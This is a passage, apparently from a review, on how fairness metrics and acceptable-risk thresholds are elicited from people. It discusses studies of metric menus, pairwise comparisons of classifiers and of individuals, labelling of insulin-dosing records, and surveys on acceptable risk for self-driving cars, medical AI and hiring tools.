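The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Some who said yes to statistical parity meant that equal rates would be enough to make the tool fair. Of those who said no, some thought a fair tool could have unequal rates, and others objected to forcing the rates to be equal. A behavioral constraint is mandatory, so the interviewer should ask whether the limit should be mandatory: "If the gap is larger than this, should the employer have to stop using the tool?"

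In the oldest of the three studies, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) inferred a metric from people's choices instead of asking them to name one. They recruited 100 online workers for a task about predicting crime and 100 for a task about predicting skin cancer. Each test showed the race, gender and actual outcomes of ten people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

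A program compared each person's answers with four metrics: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong). All four started with the same probability. After each answer, the program raised the probability of the metrics that fitted it and picked a new test to distinguish between the remaining candidates. This took at most 20 tests per person, whereas random tests would have taken at least 600. The program matched 80% of people to demographic parity in the crime task and 73% in the cancer task. The researchers had expected the most common match to be equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

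A match means that demographic parity predicted a person's answers better than three alternatives did, not that the person would approve it as a rule. Srivastava and colleagues also ran a smaller version that displayed the gap under each metric. In that version, 17 of 20 people followed demographic parity for crime, but only nine of 20 did for cancer. The paper's claim that a majority still followed demographic parity is therefore true only for crime.

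| | Srivastava and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Crime, skin cancer | Child maltreatment | Credit |
| Participants | 100 online workers per task | 8 from social work programs, 4 parents | 26 potential loan applicants |
| Menu | Four metrics, which most participants never saw | Three approaches, yes or no to each | Eight metrics or a custom one for each feature |
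| Cases on display | Ten people at a time | Pairs of cases | 200 applicants, with group totals |
| Support for demographic parity | Best match for 80% and 73% of people | 43.3% of answers | None |

### Why the answers differ

The set of available metrics explains part of the difference. When Srivastava and colleagues removed demographic parity and added two other metrics, the program could not confidently match about half of the participants to any metric. They take this as support for their original result, and it does suggest that people had no strong second choice. But in this version of the crime task, the most common match was equal false positive rates, with 32% of participants. If the researchers had left out demographic parity from the start, they might well have reported equal false positive rates as the public's view of fairness.

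In the loan study, people who cared about selection rates could choose conditional statistical parity, a more refined version of demographic parity that neither earlier study offered. In the follow-up, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues worked with 18 people on the same credit data and let them combine metrics or build new ones. The most common combination was demographic parity with counterfactual fairness, although only two people used it. So the zero in the first study does not show that lay people have no use for demographic parity.

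A menu has a larger effect when it omits a whole kind of concern. The 18 participants in the follow-up wrote 47 criteria. The largest category, with 18 criteria, was about which features the model may use or how much weight they may have, while 15 criteria used an existing metric unchanged. The first study gave participants no way to enter rules about features, and the researchers excluded such rules from the analysis when people raised them anyway.

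The domain matters too. Only three of Cheng and colleagues' 12 participants wanted equal high-risk rates for children of different ages, since a toddler can't report abuse and may be in more danger. It is harder to think of a similar reason to treat loan applicants differently based on whether they have a telephone. But the domain can't explain everything, because most answers in Srivastava and colleagues' study fitted demographic parity even when there was a good reason to expect unequal predictions. Participants had been told that people with certain skin tones may be more likely to develop skin cancer.

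The display is a likelier explanation for that result. With ten people on the screen, participants can easily see that an algorithm has labeled only Black women as future offenders. To compare false negative rates, they must first find the people who did reoffend and then count the errors within each group, which may contain only two or three people. Participants may have chosen the easiest comparison. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and this one to the context and the method, including their choice to interview relevant stakeholders rather than crowdworkers. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

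*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the information people see changes what they choose. The researchers asked 85 people to rate models that detect cancer in patients of two races. When participants read that separate models were equally accurate for both races, or read nothing about this, they preferred a final model with equal accuracy. When they read that the separate models reached, say, 95% for one race and 85% for the other, they gave the highest average rating to a final model that kept the gap. They rated it above a model with 95% for both, although the statistical support for that comparison was weak. This preference is strange, because the model with 95% for both is more accurate for one race and equally accurate for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the first figures they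 saw as a reference point. Most participants knew some machine learning, so lay people may react differently, but an interface that opens with the current gap could plausibly make that gap look normal.

People choose differently when they can see how much equality reduces accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues kept the two algorithms equally accurate in every test, so choosing demographic parity did not lower accuracy. In a separate survey, they offered a choice among an algorithm with 94% accuracy overall (89% for women and 99% for men), one with 86% for both, and one in between. More people favored accuracy over equality when the predictions concerned skin cancer or prison time than when they concerned flu or bail. Several of Cheng and colleagues' participants, including some who supported equalized odds, did not want to lower accuracy for one group to match another. The loan study's participants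 set their thresholds without seeing how much accuracy would be lost.

A threshold on a gap does not prevent that kind of leveling down. In the screening example, the employer could cut the gap in false negative rates from 15 points to five by inviting 20 more qualified older applicants or by rejecting 40 more qualified younger ones. An interface should show both options before anyone approves the constraint. A person who dislikes the second option can add a limit on the false negative rate itself, as three participants in the follow-up did for people with good credit.

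*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises the more basic objection that research matching metrics to public opinion assumes people are good judges of what is fair. This objection has less force when the aim is only to record what a particular group wants to prevent, but it matters a lot if an employer cites the group's choice as proof that the tool is fair.

### What a custom metric demands of the implementer

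In the first loan study, the researcher wrote down a description of each custom metric, and nobody had to compute it. Some of the descriptions were not really new. Two participants asked for equal opportunity together with the "true negative rate", the share of unqualified people whom the system rejects. If they wanted this rate to be equal across groups, they were describing equalized odds, which was already one of the options. The implementer should first check whether a description matches an existing metric, since an existing metric comes with a tested formula.

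In the follow-up, the interface let people define a new metric by building a probability from menus, choosing an outcome, a group and extra conditions. It could not handle some requests, such as removing a feature from the model, so the researchers wrote code for those during the session. An employer who offers a custom option needs someone who can write such code.

Small errors can occur when a person's criterion is translated into an inequality. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues describe one participant's criterion as comparing foreign and other workers who have bad credit and loans of up to one year. The formula printed with it covers durations from 0 to 24, and the dataset records duration in months, so the formula would include people with two-year loans. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but in a working system the inequality would measure something different from what the person meant.

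When someone chooses more than one metric, the implementer needs a rule for combining them. Suppose an older applicant wants the screening tool to satisfy equal opportunity and also wants the share of invited people who are qualified to be the same in both age groups. The gap is 15 points in false negative rates and about three points in the share qualified, and the threshold for each is ten points. If both conditions must hold, $g$ is the larger of the two values, +0.05, and the tool fails. If the implementer averages the gaps instead, the result is about nine points, and the tool passes because the small gap offsets the large one. The follow-up's interface offered "and", "or", weights and an order of priority, and all eight combinations that people built used "and". That is a reasonable default, but the implementer should confirm it.

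A higher score also has to mean the same thing on every metric. Luo and colleagues calculate counterfactual fairness as the share of applicants whose prediction stays the same, so a high score is good, whereas a large gap is bad. The implementer has to subtract that share from one before applying a threshold. If a new metric has no known maximum, "5% unfairness" has no clear meaning until someone defines the scale.

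The choice of metric also determines what access the implementer needs. A log of decisions and ages is enough to calculate selection rates, but checking counterfactual fairness requires rerunning the tool on altered applications, which a vendor may not allow. Checking that gender has no weight in the model requires looking inside it, which most employers who buy screening software can't do. An interface should show which of these checks are possible before people choose a metric.

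Long lists of demands may also be impossible to meet together. The participant who applied a three-part combination to eight features created at least 24 conditions, and an algorithm that had to satisfy all of them could easily return "No Solution Found". The implementer would then need to know which conditions to relax first. In the follow-up, 13 of the 18 participants prioritized their criteria, some by requiring a certain number to pass and others by naming the few that had to pass. Asking for these priorities during the session is better than leaving the implementer to guess them later.

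## Inferring the constraint from comparisons and labelled cases

Choosing a metric from a menu requires people to understand what each one measures. In several other methods, people never see a formula and instead answer simpler questions, such as which of two tools is better, whether two applicants deserve the same treatment, or whether something went wrong on a particular day. A program then works out the formula from their answers.

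### Choosing the better of two tools

Most doctors would say that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, but few could say how many times worse. They may still be able to compare the mistakes of two diagnostic systems and pick the better system. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposed metric elicitation, which uses a series of such choices to recover the weight a person gives each kind of mistake.

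The simplest version assumes that the person values a tool by a weighted sum:

$$\text{value} = m_1 \cdot TP + m_0 \cdot TN$$

For a hiring tool, $TP$ (true positives) is the number of qualified people it invites, and $TN$ (true negatives) is the number of unqualified people it rejects. Doubling both the weight $m_1$ on $TP$ and the weight $m_0$ on $TN$ never changes which tool is better, so only the ratio of the weights matters. A single angle $\theta$ can represent this ratio, with $m_1 = \cos\theta$ and $m_0 = \sin\theta$. At 0° the person cares only about inviting qualified people, and at 90° only about rejecting unqualified ones. Someone who thinks rejecting a qualified person is three times as bad as inviting an unqualified one is at 18.4°.

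Each angle has its own best tool, which invites everyone whose estimated chance of being qualified is at least $m_0/(m_1+m_0)$. At three to one, that means anyone with a chance of 25% or more. Along the line of best tools from 0° to 90°, the person's approval rises until it reaches their own angle and then falls. Because there is only one peak, a binary search can find it:

1. Start with the range from 0° to 90°.
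2. Divide the range into four equal parts and find the best tool for each of the five boundary angles.
3. Ask the person to compare each tool with the next one, which takes four questions.
4. Keep the half of the range around the tool that won.
5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

Half of the 400 older applicants in the screening example are qualified. We assume the vendor can adjust the tool anywhere from inviting everyone to inviting no one. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume the best tool at angle $\theta$ invites a share $\cos\theta$ of the qualified applicants and rejects a share $\sin\theta$ of the unqualified ones. A careers adviser weighs the two mistakes at three to one but couldn't state that ratio.

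| Tool | Angle | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people invited | Mistakes weighted three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 22.5° | 15 | 123 | 168 |
| C | 45° | 59 | 59 | 236 |
| D | 67.5° | 123 | 15 | 384 |
| E | 90° | 200 | 0 | 600 |

The adviser prefers B to A, B to C, C to D and D to E, so the search keeps the range from 0° to 45°. The next four questions introduce two more tools. The one at 11.25° rejects 4 qualified people and invites 161 unqualified ones, and the one at 33.75° rejects 34 and invites 89. The adviser prefers B to both, which leaves the range from 11.25° to 33.75°. The eight answers show that the adviser considers a wrongful rejection between 1.5 and 5 times as bad as a wrongful invitation.

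Every round takes four questions and halves the range, so the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the precision. Making the result a thousand times more precise takes about ten more rounds, or 40 more questions. Hiranandani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this logarithmic rate. In their simulations, where a program answered according to known weights, the search recovered those weights to within 0.01.

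### What wrong answers do to the search

Real people make mistakes, especially when two tools are nearly equally good. In the third round, the adviser compares B with a tool at 16.9° that rejects 9 qualified people and invites 142 unqualified ones. Lower scores are better, and when the figures are rounded to whole people, B scores 168 and the other tool 169. With unrounded figures, the other tool is better, at 167.8 to B's 169.1. Choosing B is a mistake, but it does little harm here because the resulting range, 16.9° to 28.1°, still contains the adviser's true angle.

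Hiranandani and colleagues assume that all wrong answers are of this kind. In their model, a person may answer wrongly only when the values of the two tools differ by less than some amount $\epsilon_\Omega$. The error in the recovered weights is at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with more questions and one proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_\Omega}$. More questions can't reduce the second term, so past a certain point, making the comparisons clearer is better than asking more of them.

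A careless early answer is much worse. If the adviser misreads the first set of charts and picks C over B, the search keeps 22.5° to 67.5° and permanently excludes 18.4°. Even if every later answer is correct, the program will report a ratio of about 2.4 to one. Some wrong answers create an impossible pattern, such as preferring both A and C to B, and the algorithm has a default direction for these cases. A careful interviewer would repeat a few early questions at the end and start again if the answers changed.

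### A study with ten people

Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, tried the method on ten people aged 25 to 28, all with at least some graduate education. Five had no expertise in machine learning. Over a video call, the participants compared pairs of computer systems for diagnosing cancer, shown as flow charts and bar charts of what happened to 100 patients. Each round of the search had at most three questions, and the search stopped once the range was 0.05 or narrower, which takes about five rounds. Each person then answered fifteen more questions about random pairs, without knowing that these were a check on the result.

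| Subject | Weight on healthy patients correctly cleared | Weight on cancers correctly found | Ratio | Check answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 7 to 1 | 87% |
| S5 | 0.328 | 0.672 | 2 to 1 | 73% |
| S7 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 31 to 1 | 100% |
| S8 | 0.359 | 0.641 | 1.8 to 1 | 87% |

For nine of the ten people, the recovered weights predicted at least 87% of the check answers. Hiranandani acknowledges that this result is hard to judge without a baseline, which is probably a serious problem. The rule "always pick the system that misses fewer cancers" would give the same answer as someone with a ratio of 7 on about 95% of random pairs. Even weighing both mistakes equally would match that person on about 80%. Fifteen random questions therefore do little to confirm that a person's ratio is 7 rather than 31. A much better check would use pairs that people with those two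 ratios would judge differently.

The interviews give better support for the basic idea. Everyone said that missing a cancer was the worse mistake, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse, and they agreed that comparing two systems was easier. They found close pairs difficult and seemed to take longer over them, though the study didn't time their answers. Some people eventually ignored everything except the two kinds of mistakes, so Hiranandani suggests showing only those. He also suggests counting patients out of 10,000 instead of 100, because rounding had made some comparisons trivial.

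### Why a trade-off is not yet a limit

None of this covers a gap between groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, add one by assuming that the person judges a tool by a cost with two parts:

$$\text{cost} = (1-\lambda)\,(\text{weighted error rates}) + \lambda\,(\text{weighted gaps between groups})$$

The procedure first finds the weights on the error rates by asking a person to compare tools that treat all groups identically, so every gap is zero. It then finds the weights on the gaps, and finally $\lambda$, which measures how much the gaps matter relative to the errors. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of unknown weights, but each question becomes harder. With two groups and two error rates, a person must consider eight numbers to compare two tools.

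Later work extends the range of preferences the method can recover. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) allows squared gaps, so that a gap of 20 points can count four times as much as a gap of 10. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds considerations such as money and delay. Both teams tested their methods on simulated answers, so neither paper shows that people can answer the questions.

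Even accurate weights describe a trade-off, not a limit. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the overall false negative rate and the gap in that rate between age groups. The tool in the screening example rejects 40% of all qualified applicants and has a gap of 15 points, for an average of 27.5. A second tool rejects 40% of the qualified older applicants and 10% of the qualified younger ones. Its overall rate is 20% and its gap is 30 points, for an average of 25. Because the lower average is better, the person should prefer the second tool, even though its gap is three times the ten-point threshold. The older applicants are also better off with it, which is a fair argument against limiting the gap alone. But an employer who has promised to keep the gap under ten points can't use this average to check the promise.

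More comparisons would not help, because a person can say which of two tools is better even if both are unacceptable. Someone has to ask separately for the worst tool the person would still accept. If that tool has a cost of 20, then $g$ is a tool's cost minus 20, and both tools above fail.

One subject in the cancer study already seemed to have a limit in mind, and tried to minimize missed cancers "but not when very large number of false positives were there". A weighted sum can't express such a limit, because it trades one kind of mistake for the other at a fixed rate, however many there are.

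### Judging pairs of people

People can compare individuals instead of whole tools. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) relies on people's ability to recognize unfairness in a specific case. Its method shows respondents two people, A and B, and offers four answers: treat them the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. Respondents don't have to say what either person should receive.

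Each answer becomes an inequality. If a judge says that person $j$ should do at least as well as person $i$, then $i$'s chance of a favorable decision should not exceed $j$'s. "Treat them the same" produces one inequality in each direction. Satisfying all of them exactly is usually impractical, so the algorithm looks for the most accurate model that keeps the violations small:

$$\min_{D,\ \alpha \ge 0} \ \text{err}(D) \quad \text{subject to}$$

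$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\,[h(x_i) - h(x_j)] \le \alpha_{ij} + \gamma \ \text{ for every pair}, \qquad \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij} \le \eta$$

$D$ is a random mixture of classifiers, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a favorable decision and 0 otherwise, so the first constraint compares two people's chances of a favorable decision. $\gamma$ is a difference small enough to ignore, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the amount by which the difference exceeds $\gamma$. $w_{ij}$ is the share of judges who asked for that inequality, and $|A|$ is the number of comparisons, counting each direction separately. $\eta$ caps the average violation, so in the usual form $g$ is the average violation minus $\eta$.

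Suppose the adviser says that a 58-year-old should do at least as well as a 34-year-old with the same license, but the tool gives the 58-year-old a 50% chance of an interview and the 34-year-old an 80% chance. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the violation is 0.2. If the adviser is the only judge and makes 100 comparisons, an $\eta$ of 0.01 lets the tool treat five pairs this badly and still pass. A cap on the average violation therefore suits someone concerned about the general pattern. Someone who thinks that no pair should be treated this way needs $\eta = 0$.

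The problem always has a solution, because a model that treats everyone identically satisfies every inequality. A solution isn't necessarily useful, though, since a model that rejects everyone also satisfies them all.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 43 undergraduates. They used records of 5,829 Florida defendants, which the news organization ProPublica had gathered to study COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with details such as age, race and prior offenses, and said whether the model should treat the two equally, a simpler question than the four-way choice. Together the students produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 each.

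For some students, the algorithm could greatly reduce the violations with only slightly more errors. For others, the trade-off was about as bad as it could be, and the only way to reduce violations was to mix in random predictions. Students who set more constraints generally got less accurate models (the correlation was 0.69). But among those who set about 16, the error rate still varied by nearly eight percentage points. The full range was from 32% for the best unconstrained model to 50% for the worst constrained one. When the researchers pooled all the constraints, they could keep the best model's accuracy by tolerating an average violation of about 25%. They interpret this as roughly a quarter of the constraints causing all the difficulty. It would be worth asking the judges about those constraints again before accepting a less accurate model.

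Jung and colleagues stress that the students were not people affected by such predictions. The results also come from the same records that the algorithm trained on. The experiment shows that the algorithm can work with real judgments, but it didn't test whether 50 pairs capture what a person means by fairness.

### From "alike" to an acceptable difference

Even when people agree that two individuals should be treated alike, someone must still choose $\gamma$. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) separates that choice from the judgment of who is similar. Ten annotators first judged whether the two defendants in each pair were similar, using 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.549 and 0.512 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their majority votes then determined a formula for similarity.

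In the second stage, 30 Black and 30 white respondents each looked at 200 pairs that this formula counted as similar, with a model's risk scores, and said whether the difference in scores was acceptable. The median tolerance was 0.039 for Black respondents and 0.063 for white respondents, on scores from 0 to 1. Shah cautions that the study does not establish a real difference between the two groups. At these values, a respondent is as likely to reject a difference as to accept it, so a threshold set there would allow many differences that people object to.

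When Shah trained a model with the elicited tolerances instead of 0.10 for everyone, the violation rate fell from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. But Shah also found a way to satisfy the constraint without changing any decisions. Moving every score nine tenths of the way toward 0.5 changes two defendants' scores from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.52 and 0.49. The difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.03, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the first defendant is still high risk and the second still low risk. Doing this to all of the model's scores eliminated all observed violations and left accuracy unchanged. If people care about decisions, the constraint has to measure decisions, as Jung and colleagues' does.

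Other researchers have changed the question. Jung and colleagues describe earlier work by Gillen and others in which a judge only points out pairs that the system has treated unfairly. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns a similarity formula from questions about three people at a time. It uses a standard statistical model of choice in which people answer less reliably when the options are close. This is more realistic than assuming that people are always right about clear cases, but it doesn't cover a judge who consistently misunderstands the task.

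### Labeling what went wrong

Sometimes a person doesn't need to compare anything. A doctor can look at a day's record and see that the patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low. Thomas and colleagues turn such labels into a constraint for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy, a rule for making a sequence of decisions. The user assigns −1 to a record that contains the undesirable behavior and 0 to one that doesn't. The measure is then

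$$g = \Pr(\text{undesirable record under the new policy}) - \Pr(\text{undesirable record under the current policy})$$

so $g$ is at most 0 if the new policy causes the problem no more often than the current one. The threshold comes from current practice, which is convenient if current practice is tolerable. If a clinic's present dosing causes dangerous lows on one day in ten, this constraint allows a new policy to do the same.

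The algorithm uses importance sampling to estimate how often the problem would occur under a policy that nobody has used. This method gives more weight to past records in which the decisions resemble those of the new policy. It only works if past decisions varied. If a patient has always used the same settings, the records contain no information about other settings.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal trials. The patient ate three meals a day at random times and in random amounts. Before each meal, a calculator recommended an insulin dose:

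$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR}$$

A physician has to adjust the settings $CF$ and $CR$ for each patient. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates adds 7.1 units of insulin when $CR$ is 8.5 and 5.5 units when $CR$ is 11. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. The simulated physician let $CR$ vary from 8.5 to 11 and $CF$ from 10 to 15, which included some dangerous settings.

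The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original one. It discarded those it could not show to be safe at a failure probability of 5%, and chose the one with the best predicted blood sugar control from the rest. The baseline algorithm used the same data and the same 27 ranges but had no constraint, though its objective already penalized low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar.

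Across 200 trials, the baseline often chose settings that made low blood sugar more prevalent, mainly when it had less than about 75 days of data, while the constrained algorithm never did. The constrained algorithm sometimes found an improvement with one month of data, and always did with about five months. Until then it often kept the physician's settings. Without an extra technique for reducing noise in its estimates, it did sometimes make low blood sugar worse, though in well under 5% of trials.

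Time spent with high blood sugar rose under both algorithms. Thomas and colleagues point out that the constrained algorithm had no instruction to prevent this. A doctor who labels only the days with low blood sugar should expect the same result, since reducing insulin prevents lows but causes more highs.

In this experiment, a formula calculated how far blood sugar fell below the target during each minute of the day, and nobody labeled anything by hand. The formula gives much more information than a yes-or-no label. When the researchers counted only the minutes at or below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data, and with a single label for each day it would probably need even more. With 60 days of records, only about 15 would fall within any one of the narrower ranges, and if a dangerous low occurs on one day in 50, those 15 days would probably include none. The result therefore supports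 the constraint more than it supports labeling as a way to obtain one.

### Choosing among the methods

| | Comparing tools | Judging pairs of people | Labeling records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | About 15 questions for one ratio | 50 to 200 pairs per person in the studies above | One label per record, or three hours for 180 records at a minute each |
| What the person must know | How to read error counts, and what each mistake costs | Which differences between people should matter | What the harm looks like in a record |
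| Where the limit comes from | A separate question | Whoever sets $\gamma$ and $\eta$ | The current rate of harm |

Labeling is the easiest task for a non-expert, but it can't capture every concern. "Must not shut out older applicants" is about a difference between groups, which no single application record can show. A careers adviser could label individual rejections as wrongful, and an analyst could then compare the rates of wrongful rejection for older and younger applicants. But the analyst would be choosing the metric, which these methods were supposed to infer from people's answers. Judging pairs works better for a complaint about two particular people, and comparing tools works better for someone responsible for overall results, such as a hospital director.

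One bad answer in a search over tools can also distort the whole measure, because the search recovers only a few numbers. A mistaken judgment about two people adds just one wrong inequality to many, and if several judges see the same pair, the other judges can outweigh the mistake.

The effect of labeling mistakes depends on whether they are random. If a doctor overlooks a random fifth of the dangerous lows under both the old and the new policy, both measured rates shrink by about a fifth and $g$ keeps its sign. But suppose the doctor notices only daytime lows. The old policy causes six daytime and four nighttime lows per 100 days, and the new one causes three and nine. The labels show a fall from six to three, while the true number has risen from ten to twelve. More records of the same kind would only make the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer, so someone should check a sample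 of the records labeled as safe against the full glucose readings.

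## Asking people how much is too much

The ten percentage points in the careers adviser's fit criterion are still a placeholder. Unless a law already sets the limit, someone has to choose it, which is usually harder than choosing the measure. Most people recognize the harm they want to prevent, but few have had to decide how much of it they would allow.

### Numbers, levels, trade-offs and baselines

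The quickest method is to ask people for a number. An AI tool at a Copenhagen hospital misread its first patient's knee X-ray, which left the team wondering how many errors were acceptable. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked the radiology staff what error rate they would accept on such X-rays, first from human readers and then from AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

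Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points for AI. The researchers had excluded one person who allowed AI an error rate of 80%. Including that answer would have raised the average for AI to 8.4%, so a median would be safer. The 6.8% limit would also rule out both of the department's options, since human readers were wrong 10–14% of the time in earlier tests and the algorithm was wrong 13% of the time.

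People may also misunderstand the scale. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The slider ran from 0% (the average accident rate) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% of respondents would ride in a car that was 10% safer. But the researchers suspect that many people read the slider as a ranking. Someone who chose 80 to mean "safer than 80% of drivers" would have been recorded as requiring 80% fewer accidents. A second survey used a ranking slider, but the explanation above it still described percentage cuts in the risk of death, so the change probably didn't remove the confusion.

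Asking people to accept or reject stated levels avoids some of this, since everyone judges the same statement, but the options can restrict the answers. *Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* describes a survey that offered five levels of sensitivity (the share of cancers the AI detects), from 80% to 99%, so a radiologist who would have tolerated 75% could not say so.

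Unlike either of these methods, trade-off questions show people what they would give up under a stricter limit. *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* uses the threshold technique. Participants imagined that they had a 60% chance of developing the disease and that a drug could reduce it to 20% but might have side effects. The researchers raised or lowered the risk of one side effect until the participant's choice changed, and the risk at that point was the participant's maximum acceptable risk.

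For the screening example, an interviewer could tell an older applicant that the tool replies in two days, while recruiters take six weeks. If the applicant would accept a gap of 5 points in false negative rates but not 10, the interviewer asks about 7. The limit depends on the benefit, so it could change if recruiters started replying within a week. The applicant also has to be the one who benefits. Fischhoff (1994) proposes in *Acceptable Risk* that a technology's risk is acceptable only if the benefits outweigh the risks for every member of society. A tool that mainly saves the employer money gives older applicants nothing in exchange for the gap.

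Ranking whole packages also reveals trade-offs, but it's hard work for respondents. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked people to rank 13 ways of reading eye scans. These differed in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), speed, whether a human or AI read the scan first, and whether anyone checked the result. Of the 374 people who responded, 181 finished. Their average scores imply that they would prefer 20% errors with a human check (−0.03) to 5% errors without one (−0.79). That would be strange if the error rate describes the final result, but people may have assumed that the checker would catch most of the errors, and so expected a final error rate below 20%.

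Limits measured separately can also be too lenient when combined. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) point out in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* that the usual estimates find the limit for one risk while holding the others fixed, although patients have to accept all of them together. An applicant who would tolerate either a seven-point gap or a lack of reasons for rejections might refuse a tool with both faults. The interviewer should therefore describe a tool that is at every limit at once and ask whether the person would still accept it.

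Finally, people can set a limit by comparing AI with whoever does the job now. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked 122 Australian dermatologists whether AI should match or beat the best, average or worst dermatologist. For supporting a dermatologist's diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as good as the best, compared with 38% for melanoma screening by non-specialists. So a limit for one use may not suit another, even when the same people judge the same technology.

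This kind of answer is easy to give, but someone then has to measure the baseline. A limit taken from current practice is also only as good as that practice, as with the insulin policies.

### Reading a limit from a curve

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, derived a limit from people's reactions to stated levels of risk. They combined a new survey in South Korea with one in China from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2018), which introduced the method. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls. Each person read statistics on road deaths and injuries, including their own country's, and then judged either human-driven or self-driving cars.

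Respondents then saw a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. The eight death rates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. For each risk, people could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Liu and colleagues counted "hard to accept" as a rejection, although some people who chose it may have meant they would put up with the risk.

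The researchers calculated the share of people who accepted each frequency and fitted a logarithmic curve to the results. For deaths involving self-driving cars in South Korea, the curve was

$$A = -0.096 \ln r - 0.752$$

where $A$ is the share who accept the risk and $r$ is the number of deaths per person per year. Each tenfold reduction in risk raises acceptance by about 22 percentage points. To find a limit, someone chooses a value of $A$ and solves for $r$. At 50% acceptance,

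$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{0.5 + 0.752}{0.096}\right) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-6}$$

or 2.2 deaths per million people a year. The curve for human-driven cars, $A = -0.121 \ln r - 0.891$, gives 1.0 per 100,000 at the same acceptance rate. The table gives the South Korean limits as deaths per 10 million people a year, with ratios from less rounded figures.

| Share who accept the risk | Human-driven cars | Self-driving cars | Ratio |
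|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 530 | 180 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 100 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 20 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 0.98 | 8.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people in South Korea and China implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Nobody stated this ratio, since each person judged only one kind of car. "Four to five" is a rough summary, because the ratio averaged 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China across acceptance rates from 30% to 80%.

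As a check, the researchers told 120 young South Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. Participants rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.61 on a ten-point scale, almost the same as the 4.62 another group had given an average human-driven taxi. This fits the conclusion, but the researchers tested no other multiple in this way, so three or ten times as safe might have matched nearly as well.

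Turning the 50% limit into a constraint looks simple:

$$g = \text{deaths per person per year} - 2.2 \times 10^{-6}$$

But the choice of 50% is a value judgment that can't be justified by the survey. At that level, half of the respondents did not accept the risk. Requiring 80% acceptance would make the limit about 22 times stricter, while requiring only 30% would make it about eight times looser. Whoever chooses the percentage is deciding how many people's objections to override, and should record the percentage next to the threshold.

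The formula also depends on how many self-driving cars there are, because respondents were told to imagine that they would do all daily transportation. Suppose self-driving cars do only 1% of the driving in South Korea and are as dangerous as today's traffic, which kills 8.5 people per 100,000 a year. They would cause 0.85 deaths per million people a year and easily satisfy the formula. Either the limit has to shrink with their share of the driving, or the formula has to use deaths per kilometer.

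"Four to five times as safe" can produce yet another constraint. The 4.6 in the table is the ratio of two risks that people said they would accept. If a regulator instead divides the actual death rate by 4.6, the limit becomes about 185 deaths per 10 million people, more than eight times the 22 in the table.

### Limits stricter than the risk people live with

People say they would accept far less risk from ordinary cars than they already face. South Korea's actual traffic death rate was about eight times the rate that half the respondents accepted for human-driven cars, and China's was about 90 times. According to the South Korean curve, only about 24% of people would accept the current risk of human driving.

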